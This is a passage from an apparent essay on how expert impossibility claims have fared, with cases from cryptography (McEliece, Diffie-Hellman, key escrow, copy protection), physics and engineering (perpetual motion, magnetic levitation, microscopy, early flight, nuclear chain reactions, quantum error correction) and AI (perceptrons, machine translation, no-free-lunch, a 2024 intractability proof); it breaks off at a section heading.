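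A long record of resisting attack is some evidence that a cryptosystem is secure, but not a guarantee. The McEliece public-key system dates from 1978 and had resisted attack for nearly 50 years. In *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026) gave an efficient way to tell its public keys from random data, which is a weakness but does not by itself reveal any messages. In *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, Vedenev (2026) then proposed a way to recover the secret key. In *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, Apon (2026) replied that experiments contradict one of Vedenev's assumptions.

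The question was still open in September. Saarinen (2026) estimates in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* that recovering a key for the smallest version would take about 2¹²⁷ operations, below the AES-128 security level. The estimate assumes that the attack works as intended and does not count moving data in and out of some 350 terabytes of memory. Under Bernstein's rules, McEliece would still count as unbroken.

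There is no comparable failure rate for NIST's additional signature schemes. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) records that NIST received 50 proposals in 2023, accepted 40 and advanced 14. The other 26 should not be counted as failures, because NIST also considered speed, size and originality, and two of the 40 merged. The nine schemes that remained in May 2026 had undergone about three years of public review, and HAWK is the only one known to have failed. That is a better record than the 2017 submissions had, but the group is small and its third round had only just begun.

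The claim that the AES cipher is infeasible to break can be true even when a particular user's messages are easy to read, because an attacker may not need to break the cipher. Some implementations look up values in memory with delays that depend on the key, and researchers have recovered AES keys by measuring how long such programs take to encrypt. An attacker can also steal a key from a phone or trick its owner into revealing it.

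### Merkle's puzzles

To refute the claim that nobody can build a certain secure system, somebody has to build one that attackers cannot break, so the refutation usually depends on its own hardness assumption.

In 1974 Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed a course project on how two people who share no secret can agree on a key while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. His instructor preferred Merkle's other proposal, and Merkle dropped the course. He submitted a paper to Communications of the ACM in 1975. A reviewer wrote that the paper was outside the mainstream of cryptographic thinking, and that experience showed it was extremely dangerous to send key information unencrypted. The journal published a version in 1978.

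The reviewer's objection was reasonable, because an eavesdropper who receives every message and has unlimited computing power can work out any key the two parties agree on. Merkle replied that it is enough to make her do much more work than they do. In his method, Alice sends Bob a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a serial number and a secret key. Bob solves one at random and sends back its serial number, and Alice looks up the matching key. The eavesdropper sees the serial number but doesn't know which puzzle it came from, so she has to solve half a million on average, which takes 500 billion steps.

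In 1976 Diffie and Hellman found a method with a much larger advantage over an eavesdropper. Suppose everybody knows the prime 23 and the base 5. Alice picks the secret exponent 6 and sends Bob 8, the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23. Bob picks 15 and sends Alice 19, the remainder for 5¹⁵. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and each divides the result by 23. Both get the remainder 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper who sees only 8 and 19 has to find one of the exponents. This is easy when the prime is 23, but nobody knows how to do it on an ordinary computer with a well-chosen prime of 600 digits.

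James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, also believed that secure communication without a shared secret was impossible. He changed his mind after reading an old telephone company report in which the receiver hides a message by adding noise to the line. By 1970 he had shown that such communication was possible in principle, but GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997.

Web browsers now agree on encryption keys over a public channel whenever they connect to a secure site. This refutes the verdict against Merkle's proposal for such key agreement, at least for attackers with realistic computing power and as long as the underlying mathematical problems are as hard as assumed. A large quantum computer would break the Diffie–Hellman method, so websites have begun to add ML-KEM, a lattice-based system that came out of NIST's competition.

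### Guaranteed access for governments

Police with a warrant can tap a telephone line, and many governments want equivalent access to encrypted messages and devices. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, among them Rivest, Diffie and Bruce Schneier, warned in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that guaranteed access would make systems less secure and very expensive. Most of them co-wrote a second warning in 2015, *Keys Under Doormats*, which argued that the danger had grown.

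Many messaging apps delete each encryption key soon after use, so that a thief who steals a phone's current keys cannot read old messages. Part of the argument against guaranteed access is that it requires somebody to keep a way of recovering those messages, and whoever holds it becomes a target for criminals and foreign spies. Guaranteed access also adds complexity, which tends to introduce errors. A company operating worldwide would have to decide which governments may use the access and how to keep out the rest.

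Experience supports these warnings. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which attached information to every message so that police could recover the encryption key. The receiving chip checked this information with a 16-bit code. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that users could shut out the police by trying random values until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts. In 2004 and 2005 intruders used the wiretapping functions of a Greek mobile network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

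The best reply is that security does not have to be perfect. Phone makers already guard the keys that authenticate software updates, even though a thief with such a key could install malicious software on millions of phones. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed that they guard an unlocking key in the same way. Police would need the phone in hand, and unlocking it would permanently disable it, so the owner would notice. Critics answered that a company uses its update keys rarely and under tight control, but would need the unlocking key constantly to handle requests from thousands of police forces. No theorem settles this disagreement about how much risk an organisation can manage.

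The warnings of 1997 and 2015 thus remain well-supported expert judgments in 2026. Governments have partly bypassed them by giving up either guaranteed access or security. In 2020 French police read the messages of tens of thousands of users of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, by installing malicious software on the phones. This gave them access to one service for a few months, not to every device. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain after the government reportedly demanded access. This makes data available to police but also removes the encryption's protection against everyone else.

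### Copy protection

Schneier argued in 2001 that trying to make digital files uncopyable is like trying to make water not wet. A film company can encrypt a disc, but the customer's player must decrypt it to show the film, so the key and the decrypted film must both be somewhere inside a machine that the customer controls. Hiding the key there is a form of obfuscation, and no general method can meet the virtual black box standard for obfuscation. Even if the key stays hidden, somebody can record the screen with a camera. Only one expert needs to extract the film or write a copying program, because everybody else can then use the result.

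The evidence so far supports his view. In 1999 programmers published DeCSS, which removed the encryption from DVDs. High-definition discs launched in 2006 with stronger protection, and others began to defeat it within about a year.

Publishers can reply that they don't need to prevent copying forever. Most computer games earn much of their money soon after release, so a delay of a few months may be enough. William Volckmann studied 86 games that used Denuvo, a common protection system. He estimated that a game lost about 20% of its revenue on average if somebody broke the protection in the first week, and almost nothing if it lasted at least 12 weeks. Music companies instead largely gave up copy protection on downloads by 2009 and later earned most of their money from streaming subscriptions, which many customers find more convenient than collecting illegal copies.

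In 2026 Schneier's claim still holds for any film or song that people can play on their own devices, but publishers have worked around it well enough to run profitable businesses. Programs are easier to protect than films because a company can keep an essential part on its own servers, as many online games do. Quantum physics may eventually offer another exception, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. In 2009 Aaronson proposed using this to distribute programs that customers can run but not duplicate. This would not protect films, since viewers could still record what they see.

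## Physical limits and expert verdicts in engineering

The impossibility of copying an unknown quantum state follows from physical law. Many other impossibility claims in engineering rest only on an expert's failure to see how a machine could work. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse because experts often use physics to support their doubts too. A claim derived from a well-tested law is hard to refute, although engineers have got around several such limits by using a different method.

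### Perpetual motion

A perpetual motion machine of the first kind would give out more energy than it takes in. Inventors have tried since the Middle Ages to build one from a wheel with weights on hinged arms. The arms swing outwards on the descending side and fold inwards on the rising side, so each descending weight has more leverage than each rising one. But after a full turn every weight is back at its starting height. Lifting the weights therefore takes as much energy as their fall releases, and friction brings the wheel to a stop.

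This argument doesn't depend on the number of weights or the shape of the arms, so it covers wheels that nobody has thought of yet. Conservation of energy extends it to machines that use magnets, heat, electricity or chemical reactions. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. In modern units, a kilogram that falls 427 metres can warm a kilogram of water by 1°C. In 1918 Emmy Noether proved, for a broad class of physical theories, that energy is conserved if the laws of nature do not change over time.

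The law has also passed tests that it could have failed. In one kind of radioactive decay, some energy seemed to vanish, and Niels Bohr was prepared to give up exact conservation. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle carried away the missing energy, and physicists detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. A working perpetual motion machine would contradict all this evidence, to which the many failed machines add little.

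A perpetual motion machine of the second kind would conserve energy but run on heat from surroundings at a single temperature, like a ship that powers itself by cooling the sea. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out. An engine needs a hot source and a cold sink, and the fraction of heat it can turn into work is at most 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 550°C and a river at 20°C, the limit is 64%.

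In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines and angle trisections, partly because of its long experience with bad submissions. Decades later, Joule's work on energy conservation and Wantzel's proof that compass and straightedge can't trisect every angle supported the academy's judgment that both were impossible. A machine that nobody has to wind is still possible if it has an outside source of energy. In the 1760s James Cox built a clock that drew its energy from changes in air pressure.

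### Floating magnets

In 1842 the English mathematician Samuel Earnshaw proved a theorem that rules out stable levitation with fixed magnets. A magnet floats stably only if a small push in any direction raises its energy, as with a ball at the bottom of a bowl. If U is its energy at the point (x, y, z), the graph of U must curve upwards in all three directions. But for fixed magnets in empty space, the laws of magnetism require

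∂²U/∂x² + ∂²U/∂y² + ∂²U/∂z² = 0.

If U curves upwards in two directions, it must curve downwards in the third. A magnet that is stable against sideways pushes will therefore fall or fly upwards.

The equation assumes that the strength and direction of the magnets never change. A diamagnetic material, such as water, becomes a weak magnet that always opposes the field it is in. Its energy rises with the square of the field's strength, which can have a minimum in empty space. In 1997 Andre Geim and colleagues used this effect to float a live frog in a field of about 16 tesla, roughly 300,000 times as strong as the Earth's.

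The Levitron is a toy magnetic top that floats above a magnetic base. Its spin stops it from flipping over, and its axis keeps lining up with the surrounding field as it moves. Its magnetic energy therefore again depends only on the field's strength, and the top floats until air friction slows it down. The airport train in Shanghai avoids the theorem differently, using a controller that constantly adjusts the current in its electromagnets.

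### Microscopes and the diffraction limit

Ernst Abbe, a German physicist, found in 1873 that a light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about

d = λ/(2NA),

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Fine details spread light over wide angles, and the finest spread it so widely that the lens misses it. For light of 500 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.4, the limit is roughly 180 nanometres, which is larger than most viruses.

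The American astronomer Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), correctly noted that the nature of light limits the power of a microscope. He also wrote that no process whatever could reveal the existence of an individual molecule. William Moerner and Lothar Kador refuted this in 1989 by detecting single molecules from the light they absorb.

Microscopes can now resolve details finer than Abbe's limit by switching fluorescent molecules on and off. In a method that Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed in 1994, one beam makes a spot of molecules glow and a ring-shaped second beam switches off all but those near the centre. Abbe's limit applies to both beams, but the spot that still glows can be much smaller than either. The resolution becomes roughly d/√(1 + I/Iₛ), where d is Abbe's limit, I is the intensity of the second beam and Iₛ is the intensity at which switching off becomes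 effective. If I is 99 times Iₛ, the resolution improves from 180 nanometres to 18.

Other microscopes switch on a few scattered molecules at a time. Each molecule appears as a blur about 200 nanometres wide, but a computer can locate the centre of an isolated blur far more precisely. Under ideal conditions, 400 photons are enough to locate it to within about a twentieth of the blur's width. After thousands of exposures, the computer combines the positions into one picture. Abbe's limit still applies if all the molecules glow at once, as they do in an ordinary fluorescence microscope.

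Physicists also once had good reason to believe that a crystal one atom thick could not exist, because heat would destroy its order. Geim, who had floated the frog, isolated graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, with Konstantin Novoselov in 2004. Commenters on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* point out that the theory applies to sheets of essentially infinite size, and that a small sheet, which tends to roll up when free, is usable on a backing.

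### The case against flying machines

The geologist Joseph Le Conte argued in Popular Science Monthly in 1888 that a flying machine was physically impossible. His argument had three premises:

1. No flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds, although nature has done its utmost to exceed this limit.
2. An animal's body is a more effective machine than any that people can hope to build, so the same limit applies to flying machines.
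3. A machine with its fuel and operator would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds.

The third premise was correct. The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer weighed 750 pounds when loaded, according to The Museum of Flight's *Wright 1903 Flyer Replica*.

The second premise stopped being true within a few years. Octave Chanute, an engineer who collected reports of flying experiments, gave the figures in the conclusion to his 1894 book *Progress in Flying Machines*. Birds in ordinary flight produce about one horsepower for every 20 pounds of muscle, whereas the lightest engines of 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. Le Conte was right about the engines of his time, but he had no argument about later ones. By 1894 Hiram Maxim had built a steam engine that weighed 8 pounds per horsepower. The first premise was also false, though nobody knew it then. Fossils found in Texas in the 1970s belong to a flying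 reptile that probably weighed more than 400 pounds.

Newcomb went further than Le Conte. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he considered it fully demonstrated that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. He allowed that a new discovery might change this. The claim is easy to test because it is unusually precise about the permitted means.

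Newcomb's main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. He inferred that small machines have the advantage and that the first successful one would carry nothing heavier than an insect. The rule is correct, but it does not set a maximum size, because lift also grows with the square of the speed. A machine doubled in size can support its weight by flying 41% faster. Newcomb noted in the same chapter that a wing can bear any weight if it moves fast enough.

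Higher speed requires more power per pound, so a machine carrying one person needed an engine that was both light and powerful enough. Newcomb did not calculate whether such an engine was possible, but Chanute had years earlier. Chanute knew the same rule about size and concluded only that inventors should build as small as possible. From experiments with models, he estimated that a fixed-wing machine could carry 100 pounds per horsepower. If half of that was available for the engine, it could weigh up to 50 pounds per horsepower.

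The Wright Flyer's engine weighed 170 pounds and produced 12 horsepower, according to the National Park Service's *The Wright Flyer*. That is about 14 pounds per horsepower. The Flyer carried about 62 pounds per horsepower, much less than Chanute had expected, but this was enough because the engine was so light.

Newcomb's argument about materials assumed a particular kind of wing. In the 1901 article, he wanted a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. A steel sheet of that size weighs about three tons and would sag. The Wrights stretched cloth over two light wooden frames, one above the other, and braced them with struts and wires, so the stiffness came from the structure. Alexander Graham Bell had already objected that an inventor could change the design instead of enlarging it. Newcomb accepted this and limited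 his rule to machines of the same design, but kept his conclusion.

He also argued that a pilot could never land, because the machine would drop as soon as it slowed down, and that any engine failure would be fatal. But an aeroplane without power can glide, using its height to keep up its speed. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in Germany before a crash killed him in 1896. Chanute considered balance the most important unsolved problem, and the Wrights worked on it with gliders before they added an engine.

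Newcomb last argued from history that people had almost never solved a problem that defeated their predecessors without discovering some agency those predecessors had not imagined. He suggested that flight might be like trisecting an angle. But mathematicians had proved that trisecting an arbitrary angle with compass and straightedge is impossible, whereas the evidence against flight consisted largely of failures with engines that were too heavy. People could learn little from those failures about what a lighter engine could do.

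The Flyer's first flight, on 17 December 1903, lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, which was too short to refute a claim about long distances. The Wrights flew 24 miles in 1905, and in 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages. *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, in Scientific American, contrasted his journey with Newcomb's supposed demonstration. Newcomb's book came out more than two years after the first flight, which had received little publicity.

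Newcomb did better with another verdict in the 1901 article. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Newcomb objected that rain over dry land requires a current of moist air from elsewhere, and that producing one with explosives was like trying to redirect the Gulf Stream. He identified a physical requirement and explained why explosives could not meet it. He also began his arguments against flight with physical requirements, but there he assumed that only one design could meet them.

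### Doubts about nuclear energy

Even a careful calculation can be wrong if it leaves out a source of energy. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Sun was only tens of millions of years old, assuming that it shone by slowly contracting. The Sun actually gets its energy from nuclear reactions and is about 4.6 billion years old. Yudkowsky attributes the error to physics that nobody knew at the time.

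Nuclear reactions were already well known in September 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". A report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), calls such expectations "the merest moonshine" but omits his reasoning. The Times printed more of his reasoning, and Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces it. Rutherford was discussing the bombardment of atoms with protons. He argued that a single reaction could release much more energy than the proton supplied, but that the process as a whole would lose energy.

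The figures supported him. Splitting a lithium nucleus with a proton releases about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy). John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who first did this in 1932, gave each proton about half a million electronvolts or less. But only about one proton in a hundred million caused a reaction, so they put in roughly three million times as much energy as they got out. Shooting protons at solid targets is still not a practical way to generate power.

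Rutherford's argument did not cover a reaction that causes further reactions. The physicist Edward Teller, in an interview for Web of Stories, remembered him arguing at length that nuclei are too hard to bring together. Protons and nuclei repel each other because both have a positive charge. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge and can enter a nucleus easily. In the same speech, Rutherford described neutrons as a powerful research tool.

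Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought about the speech during a walk that autumn. In a recollection quoted by Restricted Data, he describes realising that an element which emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs could sustain a chain reaction. One neutron would lead to two, then four, and after 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not know of an element with this property.

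Rutherford's narrow claim about proton beams was therefore reasonable, but Enrico Fermi's team refuted the broader claim about any power from atoms when it started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. Rutherford may not have believed the broader claim. Backreaction describes an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford suspected neutrons might release nuclear energy and discouraged the idea because he feared a new weapon. If Jenkin is right, the remark is poor evidence about Rutherford's judgment.

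Fermi had doubted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nuclei had split. According to Szilard's later account, Fermi first responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" When Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons, and he put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

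This was an estimate of 10% probability, not a claim of impossibility. Nobody had yet measured how many neutrons fission released. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* reports that by March 1939 Fermi and Szilard, in separate experiments at Columbia University, and a French team had all found about two neutrons released for each one absorbed. These measurements resolved Fermi's doubt within a few months, which is a good reason to ask sceptics what observation would change their minds.

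A chain reaction also needed luck, because it depends on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and decays faster than the rest. On an Earth two billion years older, the share would be about 0.14%, too little for the reactor that Fermi built. Yudkowsky thinks that every route to a bomb, including making plutonium, may have required uranium-235, and that Fermi's 10% estimate may therefore have been justified.

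Like lists of false conjectures, famous errors such as Newcomb's and Rutherford's do not show how often such verdicts fail.

### Can anyone correct a quantum computer's errors?

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. After Shor published his factoring algorithm, several physicists argued that errors would make a useful quantum computer impossible.

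William Unruh pointed out in 1995 that a quantum computer cannot be perfectly isolated from its surroundings, which disturb its qubits. He found that the required isolation becomes much stricter if a calculation takes longer than about ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T is the temperature. At a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, that time is less than a billionth of a second. In 1996 Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who studied such disturbances in the laboratory, called the large quantum computer a theorist's dream and an experimenter's nightmare. They expected experiments to show why the project would fail rather than how to build the machine.

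If each operation in a quantum computer fails with probability p, a calculation with N operations runs without error with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.1% and N = 10,000, this is about 1 in 22,000. Factoring a large RSA number takes billions of operations. Ordinary computers can protect data by keeping copies and comparing them, but nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1.

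The false premise was that correcting an error requires copying or reading the data. Shor published a method in 1995 that does neither, and Andrew Steane found another independently. Both methods spread one qubit of information over several physical qubits. In the simplest version of this idea, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ becomes a|000⟩ + b|111⟩, which is one shared state, not three copies. If an error flips the second qubit, the state becomes a|010⟩ + b|101⟩. The computer then checks whether the first two qubits match and whether the last two match. These checks don't measure any qubit by itself, and they reveal nothing about a or b. Here neither pair matches, so the second qubit must have flipped, and the computer flips it back.

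Errors can also change the sign between the two parts of a qubit's state. Shor's method corrects these with a second layer of protection, which brings the total to nine physical qubits. The method also handles small, gradual errors, because the check forces the qubit into either the correct state or one with a definite error.

The correction steps can themselves go wrong, which was a serious objection to the early methods. In 1996 and 1997 several groups answered it with the threshold theorem. Suppose a code can correct any single error, so that a protected operation fails only if at least two of its parts fail. If each part fails with probability p, the operation fails with probability of about cp², where c is the number of pairs of parts that can cause a failure together. This is less than p if p is below the threshold 1/c. If c = 100 and p = 0.1%, one layer of protection lowers the failure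 probability to 1 in 10,000. Protecting the protected qubits again lowers it to 1 in a million, and a third layer lowers it to 1 in 10 billion. The number of physical qubits grows with each layer, but much more slowly than the failure probability shrinks.

Like the consensus theorem, the threshold theorem is a proof about a model. It assumes that errors are independent or only weakly correlated and that the error rate stays the same as the machine grows. An experiment has to show that adding qubits reduces errors in a real machine.

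Google reported such a result in December 2024. Its researchers stored one protected qubit in grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 data qubits, and each increase in size reduced the error rate by a factor of about 2.14. The largest version used 101 physical qubits, had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle of checks, and kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit on the chip. In 2025 a team led by Harvard researchers reported a similar improvement with up to 448 atoms, a very different kind of qubit.

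Google also tested a simpler code that guards against only one type of error. Its error rate stopped falling at about 1 in 10 billion because bursts of simultaneous errors occurred about once an hour. These bursts violate the assumption that errors are independent. On an earlier chip, the error rate stopped falling at about 1 in a million, so better hardware had already made such bursts much less damaging.

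The mathematician Gil Kalai accepts the threshold theorem but doubts that any real machine can meet its conditions. He argues that a noisy device with tens or hundreds of qubits has too little computing power to create the high-quality states that good error correction needs. He also expects errors in interacting qubits to be strongly correlated, so that many would fail together. With Yosef Rinott and Tomer Shoham, he has questioned the data behind Google's 2019 claim to have outperformed ordinary computers, and he recommends caution about the company's later results.

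The experiments of 2024 and 2025 count against Kalai's view, especially because two teams using different technologies found the same trend. They are not conclusive, because correlations that do little harm among a few hundred qubits could still matter among a million. Kalai's view is therefore an expert judgment that larger machines can test.

By 2026, theory and small experiments had refuted the argument that quantum errors cannot be corrected, but nobody had built a quantum computer that could break RSA. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take slightly less than a million physical qubits and under a week, if each operation fails about once in a thousand attempts.

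## Arguments that machines cannot learn or understand

Since the 1950s, researchers have argued that computers cannot learn certain tasks or understand language. Like the critics of flying machines, they have offered both theorems and judgments without proof. Some of the theorems are correct, but drawing a conclusion about AI from them usually requires a further premise, such as one about the size of the machine or the data it learns from.

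### What a perceptron cannot compute

A perceptron is a simple artificial neuron that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's training rule adjusts the weights after each mistake and finds suitable weights if any exist. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked which tasks have such weights.

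The simplest task without suitable weights is exclusive-or, which requires an output of 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, the four possible inputs give four inequalities:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth.

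A second layer removes the problem. Two units each add up the inputs, one with a threshold of 0.5 and the other with 1.5. The first outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and the second only if both are. A third unit, with a threshold of 0.5, subtracts the second unit's output from the first unit's output. For inputs 1 and 0, it gets 1 − 0 = 1 and outputs 1. For inputs 1 and 1, it gets 1 − 1 = 0 and outputs 0.

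The book's main theorems, which still hold, concern a stronger kind of perceptron that takes as inputs the results of small tests on a picture. Minsky and Papert proved that it can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one test looks at every point. To tell whether a figure is connected, it needs tests that cover more and more points as the picture grows.

Minsky and Papert offered only a judgment about networks with more layers. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over, and they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". One difficulty was training, because Rosenblatt's rule could not determine which inner-layer unit had caused a mistake. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which replaces the sharp threshold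 with a smooth curve and calculates how a small change to any weight in any layer would change the error. The judgment was wrong, since modern AI systems are many-layered networks trained this way.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, suggests reading Minsky and Papert's book more broadly, as claiming that larger networks could not handle complex tasks at any scale then available. On that reading, their claim was about the computing resources that networks needed, and it depended on the computers of 1969 much as Le Conte's case against flight depended on the engines of 1888.

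### The box in the pen

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was infeasible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short story in which a boy finds his toy box. The word "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Grammar and a dictionary allow both meanings, but a human reader knows how big toy boxes and writing pens are and chooses the playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do the same. He considered the idea of giving a machine a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts.

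Bar-Hillel's argument against fully automatic, high-quality translation has two premises. The first, that good translation requires knowledge of the world, has held up well. The second is that a computer could have this knowledge only if people wrote it all down for the purpose. But large language models acquire it by being trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which includes facts about boxes and playpens. When current models translate his example, "The box was in the pen," into German, they use *Laufstall* (playpen) rather than *Stift* (writing pen). This is weak evidence by itself, since the example is famous and a model may have memorised it. Stronger evidence is that the same models resolve similar ambiguities in emails and news reports written after their training ended.

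Bar-Hillel wanted researchers to lower the standard and have people correct rough machine translations. Others narrowed the task. From 1977, a Canadian system called METEO translated weather bulletins, which use few words and simple sentences. Neither approach tested his claim that no program could work out that "pen" means an enclosure in "The box was in the pen." Language models have now refuted that claim, although publishers and courts still have people check translations where an error could do serious harm.

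In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because text contains only the form of language. The language model GPT-2 could not reliably complete "Three plus five equals", and they expected any model trained on text alone to fail at this too. As Guerzhoy notes, GPT-3 succeeded at such sums in the same year.

Bender and Koller also made the conceptual claim that a model trained only on text does not understand language as people do, whatever it outputs. No test result could refute this claim, but the claim does not limit what a machine can do. They left open the possibility that a model also trained on images, or on computer code together with its results, could learn meaning in their sense.

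Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by their conclusions. One conclusion is that no program could produce human-level language, and another is that no program could do so in a feasible time. Others are that a network of the type used could not represent the necessary method, or could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. The last is that language is not a computational process at all. Surprisingly many of the arguments are about learning, including some that seem to make a stronger claim.

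### No free lunch

The best-known general limit on learning is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. He proved that every learning method does equally well on inputs outside its training data when its performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose an input consists of three bits, so there are eight possible inputs, and each has a correct answer of 0 or 1. A learner sees the answers for five inputs and must predict the other three. There are 2³ = 8 ways to fill in the missing answers, and any prediction for an input is right in exactly half of them. Averaged over these eight ways, a method that continues the pattern in the five known answers therefore scores 50%, as does a method that always predicts the opposite.

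To conclude that machine learning cannot work, one would have to assume that real problems resemble a random draw from all possible ones. Almost all possible problems are impossible to learn, even for people. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign a 0 or 1 to every 20-bit input, but fewer than 2^1,001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, so nearly every assignment has no pattern that a short program could capture.

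The problems that people care about have far more structure. A photograph of a cat, for example, still shows a cat after one pixel changes. In 2024 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real data are unusually compressible and that neural networks are likewise biased toward simplicity. They found that even untrained language models with random weights tend to produce simple sequences.

The theorem shows that a successful learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. It does not rule out a bias that suits the tasks people want machines to do.

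### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. They were arguing against the view that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and near.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and may use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of a situation s, which takes up to n bits to describe, and a behaviour b that a person might show in it. From these samples she must find a program A that fits in a memory of size K and satisfies

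Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, so |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The program has to beat this rate by ε(n), and Dr. Ingenia's method has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If ε(n) is 1/n², n is 100 and one of two possible behaviours is human-like, the program has to pick the human-like one only 50.01% of the time. As in the consensus theorem, the low standard makes an impossibility result stronger.

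The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a supply of random samples, each consisting of n bits and a label of 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two cases holds. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The task is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so it is intractable unless a widely believed conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP is false. The reduction runs as follows:

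1. Suppose that a learning method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its n-bit strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set the memory limit K to k.
3. Run M many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
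5. This answer is almost certainly right. If a perfect program exists, each run of M has some chance of finding a program that beats chance, and repetition makes success very likely. With a 1% chance per run, for example, 500 runs all fail less than 1% of the time. If no program can beat chance, M cannot find one.
6. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, so M cannot exist.

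Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy". They wrote that existing systems do not capture human behaviour even approximately, and that their apparent likeness to people disappears under rigorous testing. In their view, building abilities such as language or reasoning separately would not help, because anyone who could feasibly build and combine the parts could feasibly build the whole.

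### Does the argument prove too much?

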